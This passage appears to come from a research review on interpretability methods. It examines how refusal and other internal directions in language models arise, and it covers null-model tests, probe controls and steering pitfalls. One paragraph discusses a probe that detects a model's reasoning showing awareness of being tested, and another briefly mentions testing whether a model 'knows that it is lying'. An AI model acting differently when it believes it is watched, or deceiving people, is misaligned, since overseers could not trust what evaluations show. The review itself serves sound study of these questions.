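| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 34.8 |

Safety text helped only when it came last. The same pattern appeared after RL on arithmetic, where refusals fell 16.9 points in the copy trained on web text and 6.1 points in the copy trained on safety text, although both learned the task equally well. The size of the drop in refusals after DPO also depended on the text the model was trained on before SFT, so someone comparing only the SFT and DPO checkpoints would wrongly attribute the whole drop to DPO.

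Training on text other than safety content may also protect refusals. After DPO, a copy trained on synthetic educational text didn't refuse significantly less than the safety copy. Training on discussions of how AI should behave didn't consistently protect refusals, although that text contained more refusal phrases, so exposure to such phrases alone doesn't explain the effect.

The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so the protection wasn't specific to harmful ones. The protection fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 at 4 trillion, as the same 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. The three seeds behind these results cover only SFT and DPO, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the final pretraining window were run again.

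Lu and colleagues looked only briefly inside the models. With one seed, projecting activations onto a refusal direction didn't clearly separate the safety copy from the web copy. DPO had changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. The experiment shows that late pretraining data affects how durable refusal is, but it doesn't show where in the network the difference lies.

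### Training two kinds of refusal

Researchers can also hold pretraining constant and control the post-training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models to refuse questions they can't answer, and then harmful requests. They wanted to know whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

The test uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and another for the private number of a real person. The other two are small edits of these that a model can properly answer. For each kind of refusal, the direction is the difference in mean activation between the prompts to refuse and their matched controls, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the cosine between the two directions at the layer where they are most alike.

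| Model | Original chat model | After both rounds of refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The two directions were already similar before the extra training, which slightly reduced their similarity. The extra training therefore didn't create the shared direction. But the original models had learned to refuse during their developers' post-training, so the shared direction could have come from that post-training or from pretraining.

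Son and colleagues also report that 92–95% of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This isn't additional evidence, because it follows from the cosine c:

length along the common direction = √((1 + c)/2)

For c = 0.75, this gives 0.94. Even two directions at right angles would give 0.71, so the percentage makes the overlap sound larger than it is.

Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 81–86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. This gap was about as large in the original models, and it remained when Son and colleagues reversed the order of training.

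Behaviour depended much more on the order of training. Llama refused 15% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when it learned safety refusals last, and 75% when it learned them first. Two models can therefore share the same broad pattern of directions but differ greatly in how often they refuse. The matched prompts would not show this difference, because Son and colleagues kept only those that the original models and the main fine-tuned versions all refused or answered as intended.

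Starting the same training from a base model could show where the refusal direction comes from. Researchers could train one copy of the model only on knowledge refusals and another only on safety refusals, then compare their refusal directions. If the directions were similar, their shared component would probably come from the base model, because neither copy would have learned the other kind of refusal. The base model's pretraining data would have to contain few chatbot refusals.

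## How to divide a finding between text, architecture, pretraining and alignment training

The most direct way to find out where a direction comes from is to retrain a model with one ingredient changed, but few researchers can afford it. A cheaper test uses existing models. It applies one method to the same texts at each stage where the direction could have originated, from the words alone to the model after alignment training.

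### One measurement at every stage

| Where to measure | What a higher score than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | The wording predicts the label (compared with guessing) |
| Several untrained networks | The architecture preserves cues that the classifier missed, such as word order |
| Early pretraining checkpoints | Predicting text has begun to teach the property |
| Final base model | The rest of pretraining made it easier to read |
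| Model after each stage of post-training | That stage made it easier to read |

Every row has to use the same texts, labels, test split, token position, type of probe and score, or a difference between rows could come from the method. A property can stay readable while its direction changes, so it helps to fit a new probe in each network and also to apply the final model's direction unchanged. If the base model's data included chatbot transcripts, an earlier checkpoint is a better stand-in for ordinary pretraining. A good score in an earlier model on the same transcripts counts against the claim that only the final model has some internal state, such as knowing that it is lying.

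The text-only classifier should come first, because it takes minutes and can make the other rows unnecessary. *PRISM* (2026) describes such a check on a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025. Their probe used activations from Qwen3-32B to detect sentences in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and it was 95.1% accurate. A classifier that only counted words reached 96.5% on the same sentences, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". In the published data, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training set. The word counter still reached 96.0% without these duplicates, so they don't explain its accuracy. The check doesn't test Abdelnabi and Salem's main finding, that steering along the direction changes how often the model complies, which needs its own control.

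### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported scanning the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers often tested each one separately for a response. At a threshold of p = 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance. Some clusters of the salmon's voxels did pass, but Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that none survived a correction for the number of tests.

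*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In one example, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

Correcting for the number of tests removes those correlations, as it did for the fish. It doesn't help with a probe that reads words from a random network, because the probe's score really is far above chance. That score has to be compared with scores from networks that lack the mechanism, which the paper calls null models.

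The test has three steps. A researcher chooses a family of null networks, such as the same architecture with random weights. The researcher then chooses a test statistic T, which for a probe could be its AUROC on held-out texts, and runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B null networks. Finally,

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to T, the trained network would be one more draw from the same family. It would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1).

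With 99 null networks, p therefore can't be lower than 1/100 (0.01), however far ahead the trained network is. If two of the 99 match it, p is 0.03. With 19 null networks, the lowest possible value is 0.05, and with three it is 0.25. Bao and colleagues used one randomized Llama in their truth experiment, so their lowest possible p would be 0.5. Their result is still persuasive because the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 1.0, so researchers should report the size of the gap alongside p. Adding null networks takes little compute because they need no training.

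*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this test for two BERT tasks, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained model at any given layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

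The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the token embeddings and remains after random layers. A failed test shows only that this probe, on these texts, found no more in the trained network than in the random one. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point about negative probing results in general, because a property can be present without being linearly readable at the point probed.

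### What each null tests

Random weights are only one option, and other nulls answer different questions:

| Null | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and the texts | The activations are related to the label |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the identity of each word | Training added something to keeping track of words |
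| Random layers with trained embeddings | Learned similarities between words | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between texts | The particular axes matter |

The choice of null can change the conclusion. In a third experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and adding random layers on top lowered this to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network. Someone who compared the model only with guessing would credit its layers with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings already. But the embeddings were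 also learned in pretraining, so a null that keeps them is the wrong one for testing whether pretraining taught the model geography.

Rotating the activations can't test an ordinary linear probe. If R is the rotation, w the probe's weights and h the activations, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so a refitted probe can rotate its weights and get exactly the same scores. This rotation null is useful for testing claims about individual neurons or a direction fixed in advance.

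*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes another variation, in which every word gets a random label and a probe can succeed only by memorizing the words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one. A probe for parts of speech on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a probe on random representations, but much more selective. By that measure, training had made the grammar in that layer much easier to read without memorizing words, although accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing.

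Beating random networks is still an easy test to pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of methods for explaining AI systems, treats the equivalent check as necessary but not sufficient.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented. A researcher has a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in a chat model and runs the test on 200 new requests of each kind.

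| Stage | AUROC | Separation d |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Untrained networks, average of 99 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Base model | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| Post-trained model | 0.95 | 2.33 |

The base model scores higher than all 99 untrained networks, the best of which scores 0.77, so p = 0.01. It achieves (0.93 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 77%, of the possible improvement over the text-only score. Most of what the probe detects beyond the wording was therefore present before post-training. The 0.02 difference between the base and post-trained models may be noise, because an AUROC of 0.93 on this many requests has a standard error of about 0.013. Resampling the same requests for both models would better estimate the uncertainty in that difference.

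The total gain of 0.45 can't be divided into shares of 44% for the text, 4% for the architecture, 47% for pretraining and 4% for post-training, because the gains overlap. The base model might recognize harm without using any of the words that the text classifier relies on. If its AUROC stayed at 0.93 on requests with balanced vocabulary, the model wouldn't need those words, whereas a fall to 0.75 would mean it depends on them heavily. Both possibilities fit the table, so the 44% doesn't measure how much of the direction comes from wording.

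The percentages also depend on the scale. If the probe's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table's last column gives d. On this scale, the final gain of 0.02 is about three times as large as the gain of 0.02 from text to untrained networks, and post-training's share rises from 4% to 10%. Only the units have changed.

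How much a training stage appears to contribute also depends on the order of the stages. The last row measures what post-training adds to a network that can already separate the requests, so there is little left to improve. The same examples might have added much more if they had come earlier in training. In the experiment with safety labels, labels in pretraining helped only when post-training used them too, so we can't assign a fixed share of that effect to pretraining.

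A share can be negative. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe did worse on an untrained network than word counts did, which makes the architecture's share negative, but this doesn't mean the architecture removed part of a moral direction.

### Equal readability, different behaviour

The small gain in the last row also says little about how much post-training changed the model's behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model refuses a request with log-odds of

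−3 + g·s

where s is the request's position along the direction, 0 if harmless and 1 if harmful, and g is how strongly the layers after the probe respond to it. Post-training changes only those later layers, raising g from 1 to 6.

| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (g = 1) | 5% | 12% |
| Post-trained model (g = 6) | 5% | 95% |

The activations at the probe's layer are identical in the two models, so the probe's AUROC is the same in both. Steering does reveal the change, because adding 1 to s on harmless requests raises the refusal rate to 12% in the base model and 95% in the post-trained one.

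The test therefore also needs to steer the model at each stage with that stage's own direction, and to steer the post-trained model with the base model's direction. It should both add and subtract each direction, since *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added. Steering may have no effect even when the concept can be read accurately from the model's activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes interventions that failed to correct a model's errors despite near-perfect internal representations.

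For steering, random directions serve as the null, and the same formula gives p, with B as the number of random directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model with one random direction lowered the rate of the story events under study by 6.6 percentage points. Steering one way along the probe's direction gave a rate 23.7 points higher than the random direction did, and steering the other way gave a rate 17.8 points lower, at p < 0.001. These p-values account for variation between outputs. With a single random direction, the formula can't give a p-value below 0.5 for the claim that the probe's direction has a larger effect than random directions in general, although gaps this large make chance a less plausible explanation.

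### Comparisons that mislead

Chat templates often create false differences between base and aligned models. The base model may never have seen the template's special tokens in training, so a direction read at one of them can look absent just because the format is unfamiliar. Researchers can address this by using plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for every model, or by reading the activation at the end of the request, and by testing the official template as a separate condition.

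The typical length of activations changes during training, so a steering vector of fixed length doesn't push equally hard at every stage. Steering methods also differ in how they treat a vector's length. In *RealControlBench* (2026), some keep the original length and others rescale it, so the same strength setting can change the activations by different amounts. Scaling the vector by each model's typical activation length helps. Choosing strengths that have equal side effects on neutral text is better, because models also differ in how sensitive they are to a push of the same relative size. For probes, the activations should be standardized separately in each model before fitting.

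Methods that extract a direction from a model's own writing fail on untrained networks and very early checkpoints, so every network should process the same fixed texts. People or an unrelated model should write these texts, because text from the finished assistant may suit that assistant better than it suits the base model.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. If a researcher tests 32 layers at p = 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Dividing the threshold by 32 would fix this, but a p-value of 0.05/32 requires at least 639 null networks. The researcher can use fewer by defining T as the highest score at any layer and computing it the same way for each null network. Another option is to choose the layer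 using separate data.

Researchers should publish the scores at all layers. Taylor and colleagues argue that brain images should show weaker results as well as significant ones, because hiding everything below the threshold can make two very different patterns look identical. A plot of scores by layer can mislead in the same way if it leaves out the weaker layers.

The hardest problem to fix is that there is usually only one trained network, from a single random seed. Comparing it with ninety-nine untrained networks may give a low p-value, but that shows only that this network differs from untrained ones, not that another pretraining run would produce the same direction. Repeating pretraining is usually too expensive, but SFT can often be repeated. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used the differences between runs with different seeds as the null, and the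 effect of SFT clearly stood out from them. The effect survived when random directions replaced the trained sparse autoencoder, so it reflects SFT rather than the autoencoder's features.

### What a census would have to count

Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers on internal directions that run these controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews baselines from always guessing the most common label to probing a randomized model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, causal tests and several seeds, but not comparing a model with its earlier training stages.

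The closest audits measured other things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what each method could establish. About half (47% or 54%, depending on the treatment of conventional phrases) used stronger wording than the method supports, such as "encodes" for a linear probe result. Language models did most of the classification. Also, an overstated claim doesn't show that the experiment lacked a control.

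Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which an experiment would support a causal claim. None of the 10 papers they read in full had a section for this, nor did any of the 30 that two people coded from titles and abstracts. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common such sections are across the field.

A survey of brain imaging papers shows how to do a proper count. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, searched a medical database for fMRI papers from 2017, read all 1,020 results and kept the 388 that met fixed criteria. Of these, 4.4% reported uncorrected statistics, compared with 41% in an earlier survey of 241 papers from 2007–2012. But two other surveys, both covering leading journals in 2010–2011, had found 19% and 6%, so the choice of papers can affect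 the result as much as the year does. Papers that include a control can also use a weak one. Of the 270 studies that used one common type of correction, 142 set a looser threshold than experts recommend or didn't report it.

For internal directions, the unit should be a claim, since one paper can test a truth direction carefully and a refusal direction hardly at all. Coders would have to record several things about each claim:

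| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Readable, steerable or used |
| Stated origin | Whether the paper credits alignment training, directly or by implication |
| Controls | Text-only baseline, untrained networks and their number, base model, checkpoints, random directions |
| Match | Whether each control used the same texts, position, layer choice and score |
| Result | How much of the finding the control reproduced |

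Abstracts won't be enough, because authors often put controls in appendices. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) shows the risk of relying on them. Of 237 papers with keywords suggesting human participants, 54% reported a human evaluation. The headline figure of 0.7% comes from dividing by all papers on explainable AI, which counts every paper without the keywords as having no human evaluation.

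The form also needs an "unclear" option. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audits 25 published comparisons in research on tabular data. Of 18 claims of one type, one had an adequate control, 11 did not, and six were described too incompletely to judge. Two people should code each claim independently, using rules written in advance. Lin and Liu's coders agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed in only 57% of papers, because they differed on whether informal remarks about limitations counted.

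Such a census would count missing controls, not artifacts. A direction can be real even if nobody ran the controls, and researchers who use a text-only baseline can still mistake an inherited feature for a product of alignment training. To estimate how many claims are artifacts, researchers would have to draw a random sample of claims and run the missing comparisons. If 40 of 100 sampled claims failed, the estimate would be 40%, give or take about 10 points. It would cover only claims with available data and weights, which excludes most work on the leading companies' own models.
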